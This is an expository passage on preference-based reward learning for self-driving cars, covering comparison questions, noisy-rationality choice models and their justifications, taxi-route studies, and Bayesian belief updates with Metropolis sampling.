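# Learning driving preferences from human answers under the assumption of noisy rationality

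## What does the robot ask, and what does it already assume?

Preference-based reward learning is a family of robotics methods for learning how a person wants a machine to behave. The person answers questions like "which of these two do you like better?" instead of writing down a goal or performing the task, and a program infers a scoring rule that would explain the answers. Self-driving cars are a common test case, because there are many safe ways to drive down the same road and people disagree about which is best.

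To infer a person's preferences from their choices, the robot needs a model of how people choose. The usual assumption is that people pick the option they like better most of the time, and make more mistakes when they like the two options almost equally. Roboticists call this noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality.

### One question about one slow car

When a car is stuck behind a slower one on a two-lane road, the robot (the software that plans the car's driving) might show its passenger two short animations. In the first, the car slows down and follows, and in the second, it moves into the other lane and overtakes. The robot then asks the passenger which is better.

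Each animation shows a trajectory, a short stretch of driving represented as a sequence of states and control inputs. The state is the car's position, direction and speed, and the control inputs are steering and acceleration. A comparison question shows two or more trajectories side by side. In the comparison questions in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017), both trajectories start from the same state and the other car makes the same moves in both. This makes the trajectories easier to compare, since only the passenger's own car behaves differently. It also means the slow car never reacts to the car that overtakes it.

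Sadigh's driving simulator shows the road from above and treats each car as a point with a position, a heading and a speed. The only physics is that steering changes the heading (more quickly at higher speed), acceleration changes the speed, and friction slows the car down.

A passenger does not care about coordinates, so the next step is to boil a trajectory down to a few numbers that a passenger might care about. These numbers are features. For this simulator Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, use four. The exact formulas differ a little from one work to the next, but they go roughly like this:

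- Lane keeping is highest when the car sits at the centre of its lane and falls off quickly as the car drifts away.
- Speed measures how near the car is to the speed limit.
- Heading measures how well the car points along the road.
- Distance to other cars works as a measure of closeness. Picture a bell-shaped hill centred on the other car and stretched along the direction in which that car points, so that ten metres behind it counts as closer than ten metres to its side.

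The designer chooses the list of features by hand before the robot asks its first question. Sadigh's original version has a fifth feature for the distance to the edges of the road. *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance* (Basu, 2019) uses seven features, with extra ones for being in the right-hand lane and for driving in reverse. A passenger who cares about something missing from the list, such as gentle braking, has no direct way to express that.

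The reward function turns the features into a single score for the trajectory. In the basic method it is a weighted sum:

R(trajectory) = w₁ × lane keeping + w₂ × speed + w₃ × heading + w₄ × closeness

Each feature here is a total over all the time steps of the trajectory. The features are the same for everybody. The weights, written together as w, belong to the individual passenger, and they are what the robot tries to learn. Here is the slow-car question with made-up numbers and two made-up passengers:

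| | Follow | Overtake | Cautious passenger's weight | Hurried passenger's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Speed | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Heading | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Closeness to other cars | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Reward for the cautious passenger | 0.30 | 0.00 | | |
| Reward for the hurried passenger | 0.43 | 0.73 | | |

The cautious passenger scores following 0.30 higher than overtaking, and the hurried passenger scores overtaking higher by the same amount. Both dislike being close to other cars, and they differ mainly in how much closeness they will tolerate to go faster.

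Because of the weighted sum, only the differences between two trajectories' features matter when the robot compares them. If both trajectories have the same speed, the speed term cancels, and the answer carries no information about how much the passenger values speed taken by itself. So what the robot can learn depends heavily on which two trajectories it shows.

### Why not copy the passenger's own driving?

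Instead of asking questions, the robot could record how the passenger drives and imitate it. The standard technique, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for a reward function under which the recorded behaviour would be a good choice. But Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) point out in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* that people often find it hard to give these demonstrations. Most people cannot steer a robot arm with many joints, and they may have trouble performing an aggressive driving manoeuvre on request. Asking for a numerical score doesn't help much either, because people find it hard to say how much reward a trajectory deserves.

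Another problem is that some situations, such as having to choose between two bad outcomes, almost never appear in recorded driving. Sadigh notes that a robot that builds its own questions can create such a situation and ask about it.

These are decent reasons, but comparisons are also less informative than demonstrations. A demonstration gives the robot a whole trajectory that the person considers good, while an answer to a comparison question only shows that the person preferred one trajectory to another. Basu stresses this weakness and mentions that learning can take over a thousand comparisons when a deep neural network represents the reward. If people wanted their cars to drive the way they do, there would be a strong case for copying their driving instead of asking them questions.

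In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) studied this question with 15 students, most aged 18 to 24. The students sat in front of a projection screen with a steering wheel and pedals, a more realistic simulator than the top-down one above. In the first session, each student drove a 9.6-mile track for 15 to 20 minutes and handled 14 tasks, such as merging onto an expressway or changing lanes around a slow car.

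In a later, second session, the participants were passengers. The car performed some of the same tasks, arranged in four groups, in four styles: the participant's own recorded driving, an aggressive style, a defensive style, and another participant's driving. Participants did not know that their own driving was among the four. People in the pilot runs had recognised themselves from the simulator's twitchy steering and awkward brakes, so the researchers changed the scenery, reordered the tasks, adjusted the controls and smoothed the recordings.

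For each task, the participants rated every style on seven-point scales for comfort, safety, similarity to their own driving, and how much they would prefer it for everyday use. Separately, the researchers computed a defensiveness score for each style from measurements like the gap to the car in front and the speed in a turn.

On average, participants preferred a style that was more defensive than their own (p = .012). Nine of the 15 preferred a style other than their own on at least one of the four tasks. Yet on each task, between 80 and 93% of participants preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, and the defensiveness scores of the preferred style and the supposed own style had a correlation of .86. Between 46 and 67% of them, depending on the task, had failed to identify their own driving, and the correlation between supposed and actual own style was only .40.

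The claim that people want a *more defensive* car calls for some caution. The statistical test used about sixty pairs of scores from only 15 people, and scores from the same person tend to be similar, so the real uncertainty is larger than the p-value suggests. The effect was significant on only two of the four tasks, and it went the other way on the first, a lane change around a slowing car. Several participants already drove more defensively than the "defensive" car, and the average preferred style was more aggressive than the participants' own average style. One participant watched their own lane change and said it left more room than they would have. Participants also had to choose from four styles, which may not have included the one they would like most, and the simulator gave them no feeling of motion to help them judge speed.

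The misidentification matters more for choosing a method, whichever direction the preference goes. If around half of the participants cannot pick out their own driving, a recording of that driving is an unreliable guide to what they would enjoy as passengers. Confusion between similar styles probably explains some of the errors, but if it explained most of them, the correlation between the style participants thought was theirs and their actual style should have been well above .40.

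Basu and colleagues also found that the gap between drivers' own style and the style they preferred varied by task (p = .010), and they concluded that preferences depend on context. A method that learns one fixed set of weights per person can still capture some of this variation, because the features differ between situations. The same weights can favour a bold manoeuvre on an empty expressway and a timid one at a busy junction.

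Basu recounts the study in the third chapter of the dissertation and treats it as a reason to learn from questions instead of demonstrations.

### The two things called "prior"

The robot has two built-in assumptions before the passenger answers any questions. People loosely call both "priors", but they serve different purposes.

One assumption is the prior, the probability distribution over the passenger's weights that the robot starts with. Sadigh uses a uniform distribution over the unit ball, so all weight vectors of length 1 or less are equally likely. The robot therefore gives the same initial probability to passengers who want to stay away from other cars and to passengers who want to hit them.

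The other is the choice model, a formula for the probability of each answer given the weights. In Bayesian statistics this is a likelihood and strictly speaking no prior at all. It is prior only in the everyday sense that the designers settle it in advance, and in the basic method no answer ever changes it. The two come together in Bayes' rule:

new probability of w ∝ old probability of w × probability of the answer given w

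Enough answers will correct a poor prior over the weights, unless it ruled out the true weights from the start. But the robot uses its choice model to interpret every answer, so more answers will not correct a poor choice model and can make the robot increasingly certain of the wrong weights.

The robot needs a choice model to interpret the passenger's answers. Suppose the passenger in the slow-car example answers "overtake", and the robot knows that the passenger is either the cautious one or the hurried one from the table. If passengers tend to pick the trajectory with the higher reward, the answer points to the hurried passenger. If this passenger is bored and always taps the animation on the right, both kinds of passenger would have given the same answer, so the robot learns nothing about which one it has. If the passenger misread the question and tapped the *worse* trajectory, the answer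 points to the cautious passenger. The tap is the same in all three cases, and the robot cannot use the prior over weights to distinguish them, because the prior doesn't describe how weights lead to taps.

### Perfect choosers and noisy choosers

The simplest choice model assumes a perfectly rational passenger, who always picks the trajectory with the higher reward. Bıyık and Sadigh write this answer as the sign of the difference in reward between the two trajectories. For any given weights, every answer has probability 1 or 0 unless the two rewards are equal. Each answer divides the ball of possible weights with a flat cut through its centre, and the robot discards the weights on the side that contradicts the answer.

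Ruling out all weights that disagree with an answer is very efficient if the passenger never makes a mistake. If they make one, the robot discards the true weights. Their probability becomes zero, and because Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities, no later answer can raise it. Sometimes contradictory answers then rule out all possible weights, which at least reveals that something went wrong. In other cases, the robot settles on the wrong weights with no sign of an error. Even a careful passenger who makes a mistake on one question in twenty, on average, has about a 64% chance of making at least one over twenty questions.

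A noisily rational passenger is more likely to pick the better trajectory but may pick the other one. For two trajectories A and B, the formula is:

P(A is the answer | w) = exp(β R(A)) / [exp(β R(A)) + exp(β R(B))]

This is the same as 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (R(A) − R(B)))), so only the difference in reward matters. The exponentials come from a maximum-entropy argument. β is the rationality coefficient. When β is 0, the passenger answers at random. As β grows, the passenger approaches the perfect chooser. For any β in between, mistakes are common when the two rewards are nearly equal and rare when they are far apart, which seems about right for most decisions people make.

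With this formula, an answer that conflicts with a set of weights makes those weights less probable but never impossible, so later answers can correct for a mistaken one. But correct answers also count for less, because the robot has to allow for the chance that each of them was a mistake.

How much an answer tells the robot depends heavily on β, as the slow-car example shows. With β = 10, the hurried passenger answers "overtake" 95% of the time and the cautious passenger 5%, so a single answer is strong evidence of which passenger is in the car. With β = 1, the figures are 57% and 43%, so the same answer is very weak evidence. Basu notes that β is important for getting the model right, and that other models of human choice may also suit driving.

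Sadigh's version of the formula has no β, which amounts to setting β at 1, and this is not a neutral default. Sadigh limits the weight vector to a maximum length of 1 on the grounds that multiplying all the weights by the same positive number does not change which trajectory the passenger prefers. That is true, but if the passenger is a noisy chooser, doubling the weights also makes slips rarer, just as doubling β would. The length of the weight vector and β therefore have the same effect on the passenger's predicted answers, and answers to comparison questions cannot separate them. When the designers fix β, the units of the features and the maximum length of the weights, they also limit how reliable the model can assume any passenger to be on a given question, before any passenger has answered one.

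## Why should the chance of a choice grow exponentially with its reward?

Many formulas satisfy the statement that people choose better options more often. A passenger might make a mistake on 10% of all questions, however much the two trajectories differ in reward. Or the chance of picking the better trajectory might rise in a straight line with the reward difference until it reaches 100%. Roboticists nearly always use the exponential formula instead. The usual justification concerns what an observer should assume when they know little about the passenger. Two older justifications, from psychology and economics, are based on claims about the passenger.

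### Spreading the probability as widely as the facts allow

Suppose an observer wants to predict which of three trajectories a passenger will choose. The trajectories have rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the observer knows that the passenger gets a reward of 0.7 on average. Many sets of probabilities fit that average, including these:

| | Reward 1 | Reward 0.5 | Reward 0 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
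| Never picks the middle trajectory | 70% | 0% | 30% | 0.61 |
| Never picks the worst trajectory | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Maximum entropy | 55.4% | 29.2% | 15.4% | 0.97 |

The top two rows contain claims the observer has no evidence for, such as that the passenger never picks the middle trajectory. The principle of maximum entropy is to avoid such claims by using the most spread-out distribution that fits the known facts. Entropy measures the spread, and it is 0 when one option is certain and highest when all options are equally likely.

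To derive the formula, write rᵢ for the reward of option i, pᵢ for its probability and m for the known average. The problem is then to maximise the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

while keeping Σ pᵢrᵢ = m and Σ pᵢ = 1. The standard method is to add each constraint to the quantity being maximised, multiplied by an unknown number called a Lagrange multiplier. Call the multiplier for the average reward β and the other one λ:

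L = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ + β(Σ pᵢrᵢ − m) + λ(Σ pᵢ − 1)

At the maximum, a tiny change in any of the probabilities leaves L the same, so the derivative with respect to each pᵢ is zero:

−log pᵢ − 1 + βrᵢ + λ = 0

Therefore log pᵢ equals βrᵢ plus a constant that is the same for every option. Taking exponentials and choosing the constant so that the probabilities add up to 1 gives

pᵢ = exp(βrᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βrⱼ)

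The exponential appears because entropy contains a logarithm. The logarithm of a choice's probability increases linearly with its reward, so equal increases in reward multiply the probability by the same factor. In the table, each half-point increase in reward multiplies the probability by about 1.9.

The rationality coefficient β is chosen so that the average reward equals m. In the example, β is about 1.28. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the formula this way and describe the average as the best available reward minus an expected error, ε. A smaller error gives a larger β. If the passenger does exactly as well as random choice, β is 0. If they do worse, β is negative and they favour the trajectories with the lowest rewards.

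### The curve for two options

With only two trajectories, the formula becomes the one used for the slow-car question. Its graph is called the logistic curve, and it gives the chance that the passenger picks the trajectory with the higher reward:

| Reward difference | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 62% | 88% |
| 2 | 50% | 88% | 99.97% |

The figure of 88% appears twice because doubling β has the same effect on the probabilities as doubling the rewards, just as it has the same effect as doubling the length of the weight vector. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, points out that no set of axioms determines β.

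Statisticians call the two-option formula the Bradley–Terry model. According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023), Zermelo published it in 1928, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. The maximum-entropy derivation came later, in work by Henery in 1986 and Joe in 1988.

### Does the passenger like being random?

The same probabilities also solve a different problem, in which nobody knows the average. Instead of holding the average reward fixed, maximise

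Σ pᵢrᵢ + H/β

This is the average reward plus the entropy weighted by 1/β. Setting the derivatives to zero again makes log pᵢ equal to βrᵢ plus a constant, which gives the same exponential formula.

For the hurried passenger in the slow-car question, overtaking has a reward of 0.73 and following has a reward of 0.43. With β = 1, always overtaking scores only its reward, 0.73, because it has no entropy. Tossing a coin scores 0.58 in average reward plus 0.69 in entropy, or 1.27. Overtaking 57% of the time gives the highest score, 1.28. With β = 10, entropy counts for a tenth as much, and the best probability of overtaking is 95%.

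The formula has more sensible readings than the one this form suggests, which is that people enjoy being unpredictable. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) mentions one in which people have to spend energy finding out which option is best, so spreading their choices across the options saves effort. Pitis reads the bonus as the value of being able to choose, compared with having the same outcome imposed at random, but assumes that this value exists.

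The maximum-entropy derivation does not depend on either reading. The probabilities are spread out because the observer's knowledge is limited, and the passenger may still have definite reasons for every answer. Similarly, a 30% chance of rain reflects the limits of what the forecaster knows about the weather.

### Luce's axiom and consistency across menus

In 1959, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce assumed that the ratio between the chances of choosing two options stays the same whatever other options are available. This is Luce's choice axiom. If a passenger picks overtaking twice as often as following, then adding a third animation, in which the car pulls over, should leave that two-to-one ratio unchanged. Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives.

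By itself, the axiom only gives each option a positive strength and makes its probability proportional to that strength. To connect strength to reward, Pitis uses a stronger version, in which the ratio depends only on the difference in reward. Take three trajectories A, B and C, where A beats B by d₁ and B beats C by d₂. The ratio of A to C must equal the ratio of A to B times the ratio of B to C. If ψ(d) is the ratio for a reward difference of d, then

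ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂)

If better options always have higher probabilities, only an exponential function turns sums into products in this way. So ψ(d) = exp(βd), which is the noisy-rationality formula.

Luce's axiom is that people choose consistently from one set of options to another. It doesn't specify why they make mistakes or how often. Pitis's argument is about how artificial agents *should* choose, so it isn't evidence that people obey the axiom. People often violate it when two options are nearly identical.

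The argument also needs at least three options, which is a bigger problem for driving questions because comparison questions usually show only two. Pitis notes that with two options, any increasing function of the reward difference is compatible with the axiom. The axiom supports the exponential for pairs only if the passenger would treat the two options the same way if they appeared in a longer list.

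Researchers could test that assumption with choices between pairs. If it holds, someone who chooses A over B by two to one, and B over C by three to one, should choose A over C by six to one, or about 86% of the time. The test would need many answers from one person, because estimating a ratio means asking about the same pair repeatedly.

### Random utility and errors of a particular shape

In random utility theory, which is closely associated with the economist Daniel McFadden, the passenger always picks the trajectory that feels best at that moment. How good a trajectory feels is its true reward plus a random error. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which statisticians also use for extremes such as the largest flood of a year, the exponential formula follows exactly.

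The calculation is short. With a Gumbel error, the chance that option j feels no better than some level u is exp(−exp(−β(u − rⱼ))). Multiplying these chances for all the options adds up the terms in the exponent, and the total contains the sum S = Σⱼ exp(βrⱼ). To find the chance that option i wins, consider every level u at which it might land with all the others below it, and integrate:

P(i wins) = ∫ β exp(−β(u − rᵢ)) × exp(−S exp(−βu)) du = exp(βrᵢ) / S

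Here a larger β means smaller errors. Their standard deviation is about 1.28/β, so with β = 1 a typical error is more than four times the reward difference of 0.30 in the slow-car question. That is why the hurried passenger chose to overtake only 57% of the time.

The weak point is the assumption that errors follow a Gumbel distribution. Pitis cites a 1977 result by Yellott that, with three or more options and independent errors, Luce's axiom holds only if the errors are Gumbel-distributed. Random utility and Luce's axiom therefore agree under this assumption, but that is no reason to think that people's errors follow a Gumbel distribution. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* lists random utility among the plausible alternatives to noisy rationality, which is correct if the errors follow some other distribution.

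The shape of the error distribution hardly matters when two options have similar rewards. At a reward difference of 0.5, the chance of choosing the better option is 62% with Gumbel errors and 61% with bell-curve errors of the same standard deviation. At a difference of 2, the chances are 88% and 86%. The shape matters much more for blunders, because at a difference of 8 the chance of a wrong answer is about 1 in 3,000 with Gumbel errors and about 1 in 200,000 with bell-curve errors. A robot that assumes bell-curve errors would therefore change its estimate of a person's preferences far more after a single answer that contradicts it.

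*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), a paper about scoring language models' answers, drops the Gumbel assumption. Its method learns a distribution of scores for each answer. The distribution can have several peaks when raters disagree.

Random utility also does not specify where the errors come from. A passenger may misjudge an animation and might judge it differently the next time. But the "error" may also come from a feature that the designer left out, such as gentle braking. That error will probably be the same every time the robot asks the question, so repeating the question will not average it out.

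### What does the observer have to know?

The maximum-entropy argument requires only one number, the average reward of the passenger's choices. The robot can't know this average, because it is still asking questions to learn the passenger's rewards. In practice, the designers choose β directly, and nobody measures the average that was supposed to determine it.

Pairs are also a problem here, as they were for Luce's axiom. If the two rewards are 1 and 0 and the average is 0.8, the passenger must pick the better trajectory 80% of the time. Only one distribution fits, so maximising the spread adds nothing. For pairs, the formula makes a real prediction only when the robot uses the same β for different questions.

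Jeon and colleagues' derivation doesn't guarantee a common β. Suppose the expected error is 0.1 on every question:

- With a reward difference of 2, the passenger is wrong 5% of the time, and β is about 1.5.
- With a difference of 0.5, they are wrong 20% of the time, and β is about 2.8.
- With a difference of 0.2, they are wrong half the time, and β is 0.

The observer gets the same β for every question if they know only the total reward over the whole series and maximise the entropy of all the answers together. This seems a reasonable way to treat a questionnaire, but it adds another assumption about what the observer knows.

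Jeon and colleagues motivate their constraint with Herbert Simon's idea that people "satisfice", meaning they settle for an option above some threshold instead of looking for the best one. They overstate the connection by calling satisficing equivalent to noisy rationality. A satisficer never picks an option below the threshold, but the exponential formula gives even terrible options some probability. Under their constraint, only the *average* reward has to equal the threshold.

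Maximum entropy gives other formulas when the observer knows other facts about the passenger. If the observer knows only that the passenger picks the best trajectory 90% of the time, maximum entropy divides the remaining 10% equally among the other trajectories, however bad they are. For pairs, this is a constant error rate of 10%, with no exponential in the reward. So maximum entropy gives the noisy-rationality formula only if average reward is the right quantity to hold fixed.

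A more convincing constraint for pairs comes from sport. *To stay discovered* (2018) considers a tournament in which every player meets every other player, and fixes each player's expected number of wins. Maximum entropy then gives the Bradley–Terry model, with each player's strength appearing as a Lagrange multiplier. If the players are trajectories and the matches are comparison questions, researchers could set the constraint by counting wins, without knowing any rewards beforehand. But the model gives each trajectory its own strength, so it cannot predict anything about a trajectory that has never been compared.

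The result also depends on how the observer counts the options. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives an example with three equally good routes from A to B. Two start along the same road and split later. If the options are whole routes, each has a probability of one third. If the driver chooses at each junction, the separate route has a probability of 50%, and the two that share a road have 25% each. On the way back, the roads branch in a different order, so these probabilities change.

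Steering and acceleration vary continuously, so nobody can count the options, and the designer has to decide what "evenly spread" means. Trajectories spread evenly over steering angles will not be spread evenly over positions on the road. Pitis calls this choice of reference measure an additional modelling input, and maximum entropy does not determine it.

### What taxi drivers' routes can measure

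Ziebart and colleagues avoided needing the unknown average by using quantities they could observe. To learn taxi drivers' preferences from their routes, the researchers described each route with 22 counts, such as the miles driven on each type of road and the number of left turns. They required the model's expected counts to match the drivers' actual counts.

The companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), illustrates this with a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. The model should produce the same totals for the same trips. But it could do so by predicting that the driver avoids interstates and bridges on every trip except one, and on that trip drives in circles until the totals are right. Maximum entropy excludes this absurd solution by spreading the interstate miles and bridges over many trips.

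The derivation is the same as before, with one multiplier for each feature instead of a single multiplier for the average reward:

P(route) = exp(w · features of the route) / Σ exp(w · features of each possible route)

The multipliers are the weights w. There is no separate β, because the data determine the length of w as well as its direction, and a longer w means a more consistent driver. To find the weights, the program compares each feature's expected count with its observed count. It penalizes the feature more if the expected count is too high and less if it is too low, and repeats this until the counts match. These weights also maximize the probability of the observed routes under this formula.

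The data came from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, whose taxis carried GPS loggers for 12 weeks. The drivers covered more than 100,000 miles, on a network of over 300,000 road segments. After discarding trips that were too short, too noisy or too circular, the researchers trained on 20% of the rest and tested on the other 7,403 trips. Given the start and the destination, each method had to predict the route:

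| Method | Average share of the distance predicted correctly | Trips with at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by estimated travel time | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Noisy choice at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy over whole routes | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum margin planning looks for weights that make the driver's route clearly better than every alternative, so it works poorly when drivers are inconsistent. Most of the gain over the fastest route comes from learning the drivers' preferences at all. Moving from junctions to whole routes adds only 1.5 percentage points, though the researchers report that this difference is statistically significant.

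The difference is larger for probabilities. The average log probability rises from −7.91 to −6.85, which makes a typical route nearly three times as likely. The paper is inconsistent about whether these figures are for the training routes or the withheld ones, and they are weaker evidence if they are for the training routes.

In the companion paper, Ziebart and colleagues trained on 80% of the trips and added traffic reports, the time of day and a separate feature for each road segment. The share of the distance predicted correctly rose to 82.6%. The model also predicted 93.2% of turns at the next junction, compared with 86.2% for the best method based on how often drivers had previously turned each way.

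These results support the exponential formula well on real driving, but they concern routes through a city and provide little evidence about how close to pass another car. The researchers also pooled all 25 drivers and learned one set of weights. If one driver loves the interstate and another avoids it, the pooled model can only treat their disagreement as noise. The disagreement may be large. When the researchers asked 21 students to choose among seven routes between two familiar places, no route got more than eight votes in any of six situations, such as rush hour or after snow. A β estimated from a group like this would make each person look less consistent than they are.

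### All possible trajectories, or the two on the screen

Jeon and colleagues treat demonstrations and answers to questions as noisily rational choices from different sets of options. A driver who takes a route has, in effect, chosen it from every route they could have taken, while a passenger who answers a question has chosen between the two trajectories on the screen. The formula has the same numerator in both cases, but its denominator has two terms for an answer and one term per possible trajectory for a demonstration.

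A demonstration can be very informative because it is evidence that the driver's trajectory was better than all the others. The evidence is also risky because the robot never sees the driver's options and has to guess them. A driver who stays behind a slow car may dislike overtaking, or may not have noticed the gap. If the driver never considered overtaking but the robot counts it as an option, the robot will wrongly conclude that the driver dislikes it. The sum over all trajectories also usually has too many terms to compute, so Ziebart and colleagues compared each taxi route with only a limited class of reasonably good routes.

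A comparison question specifies exactly which options the person can choose from. Jeon and colleagues compared demonstrations with comparison questions on simulated grid maps, using simulated people who never made mistakes. Demonstrations narrowed down the reward function faster at first, but comparisons were better for fine-tuning it later.

The effect of β also depends on the number of options. Suppose the best trajectory has a reward of 1 and all others have a reward of 0. With β = 1, a passenger choosing between two trajectories picks the best one 73% of the time. A driver with the same β choosing among a thousand trajectories picks it about 0.3% of the time, and would need a β of about 7.9 to reach 73%. Designers who estimate β from how someone drives can't assume that value will fit the person's answers.

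## How does one answer change what the robot believes?

The robot's belief is its current probability for each set of weights the passenger might have, and Bayes' rule updates it after every answer. Written out in full, with a division that makes the probabilities add up to 1 again, the rule is:

new P(w) = old P(w) × P(answer | w) / Σ [old P(w′) × P(answer | w′)]

The sum runs over every possible set of weights w′. In the basic method the robot does all its learning with this rule.

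### Three possible passengers

Suppose only two features matter, speed and the gap to the car in front, and the passenger must be one of three people. One cares only about the gap, one cares only about speed, and one cares about both equally. At first the robot considers them equally likely.

The robot shows the passenger two trajectories. Trajectory 1 is one unit slower than trajectory 2 but leaves a gap two units larger, so the feature difference, ψ, is (−1, +2). The passenger picks trajectory 1.

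For the balanced passenger, the reward difference is 0.7 × (−1) + 0.7 × 2 = 0.7. The logistic formula then turns each reward difference into a chance of picking trajectory 1, and Bayes' rule turns the chances into new beliefs:

| | Gap-minded | Speed-minded | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (speed, gap) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.7, 0.7) |
| Reward difference | 2 | −1 | 0.7 |
| Chance of picking trajectory 1 at β = 1 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
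| Belief before the answer | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Belief after, β = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Belief after, β = 1 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Belief after, β = 5 | 0.51 | 0.003 | 0.49 |

If the robot had to drive immediately, it could use the average of the three sets of weights. Before the answer, the average weight was 0.57 for both features. After the answer, with β = 1, it becomes 0.41 for speed and 0.74 for the gap, so the robot would keep a larger distance.

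A larger β makes the answer much stronger evidence against the speed-minded passenger, but it can make the answer less useful for distinguishing the gap-minded passenger from the balanced one. At β = 5, the robot can barely tell these two apart, because both would almost certainly have picked trajectory 1. At β = 1, the balanced passenger would have picked the other trajectory a third of the time, so the answer favours the gap-minded passenger by 0.48 to 0.37. Some noise in the answers lets the robot learn how *strongly* a passenger prefers something, which it couldn't learn from a perfect chooser's answer to this question.

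The robot repeats the same step for each answer in a series. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) assumes that each answer depends only on the current question and the passenger's weights. The robot can then multiply together the chances of all the answers, and their order makes no difference.

This assumption is convenient but a bit optimistic. Suppose the robot asks the question above five times and the passenger picks trajectory 1 every time. At β = 1, the probability of the speed-minded passenger falls from 0.15 after the first answer to 0.002 after the fifth. If the passenger just remembered the first answer and repeated it, the last four answers added no information, and the robot is far too confident.

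### What happens after a slip

Now suppose the gap-minded passenger is in the car and taps trajectory 2 by mistake. The beliefs become:

| | Gap-minded (the truth) | Speed-minded | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| β = 1 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| β = 5 | 0.00004 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

At β = 1, the robot expects a passenger who cares about the gap to make this mistake 12% of the time, so it treats the mistake as moderate evidence against that preference. At β = 5, it expects the mistake about once in 22,000 questions, so a single mistake makes it nearly rule out the passenger's true preference.

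The number of right answers needed to make up for a mistake depends on the question. If the robot keeps asking the same question and the passenger makes no more mistakes, the gap-minded passenger becomes the most probable of the three after four right answers at β = 1, but only after 218 at β = 5. The speed-minded passenger quickly becomes improbable, but the balanced passenger would also pick trajectory 1 nearly every time, so each right answer raises the odds of the gap-minded passenger over the balanced one by only 3%.

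A question works much better if the gap-minded passenger and the balanced passenger would answer it differently. If trajectory 1 is three units slower and has a gap two units larger, the gap-minded passenger still prefers it, but the balanced passenger doesn't. Two right answers to that question are enough, even at β = 5. A robot that chooses its questions well can therefore safely trust the answers more, but only if it still gives the true weights enough probability to ask about them.

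### The unit ball limits how decisive a passenger can be

Real passengers don't come in three types, so in practice the robot starts from a uniform prior over the unit ball. Sadigh limits the weights to a length of at most 1, as do Bıyık and Sadigh, because rescaling the weights doesn't change the passenger's preferences.

Under the logistic formula, though, rescaling the weights changes how often the passenger picks the trajectory they like less. At β = 1, a passenger with weights (0, 1) picks trajectory 1 in the example 88% of the time, and one with weights (0, 0.5) picks it 73% of the time.

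A right answer favours the longer vector and a mistaken one favours the shorter, so the robot also learns something about how reliable the passenger is, without needing a separate number for it. If the answers are erratic, the belief moves towards the centre of the ball.

The trouble is at the edge of the ball. A reward difference is the length of w times the length of ψ times the cosine of the angle between them. Since w can't be longer than 1 and a cosine can't exceed 1, the reward difference can't exceed the length of ψ. This puts a ceiling on how often any passenger can pick the same trajectory:

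highest possible chance = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × length of ψ))

In the example, ψ has a length of about 2.24, so at β = 1 no passenger picks trajectory 1 more than 90% of the time. The slow-car question has smaller feature differences, so ψ has a length of only 0.68 and the maximum is 66%, which means the robot's prior gives no probability to passengers who would reliably overtake.

Many real passengers would choose to overtake more often than the model allows. If such a passenger answered 20 questions of this kind and always chose to overtake, the robot would have to treat the streak as luck, because its model gives that streak a probability of at most 1 in 3,700. The robot would favour the right weights but be much less sure of them than it should be. The designer can raise the ceiling on an answer's probability by choosing a larger β, allowing longer weight vectors or measuring the features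 in smaller units. With β = 5, the ceiling for the slow-car question is 97%.

The uniform prior also assumes a level of noise in passengers' answers, which depends on the number of features. With two features, a quarter of the unit ball lies within half a unit of the centre. This falls to 6% with four features and to less than 1% with the seven that Basu uses. Each added feature therefore makes the robot expect longer weight vectors, which means more decisive passengers. It is hard to see why adding a feature, such as one for driving in reverse, should make passengers more decisive.

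The designer could avoid this by fixing the length of the weights at 1, so that only β sets the noise level. But the robot's belief is easier to compute over the whole ball than over its surface, because the ball is convex. This means that a straight line between any two points in the ball stays inside it.

### A random walk through the weights

A calculator is enough to do the update for three candidates, but when there are five weights that can take any value, the sum in Bayes' rule becomes an integral over a five-dimensional ball. A grid with 100 values for each weight would have ten billion points, and the robot would need to update all of them after every answer.

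Sadigh represents the belief with a collection of samples instead, so that weights with a higher probability appear more often. To draw them, the program uses the Metropolis algorithm, which is a random walk through the ball:

1. Start at some set of weights and compute its score, which is its prior probability times the chance of every answer so far.
2. Propose a small random step to new weights and compute their score.
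3. If the new score is higher, take the step.
4. If it is lower, take the step with a probability equal to the new score divided by the old one. Otherwise stay, and count the current weights again.
5. Repeat many times.

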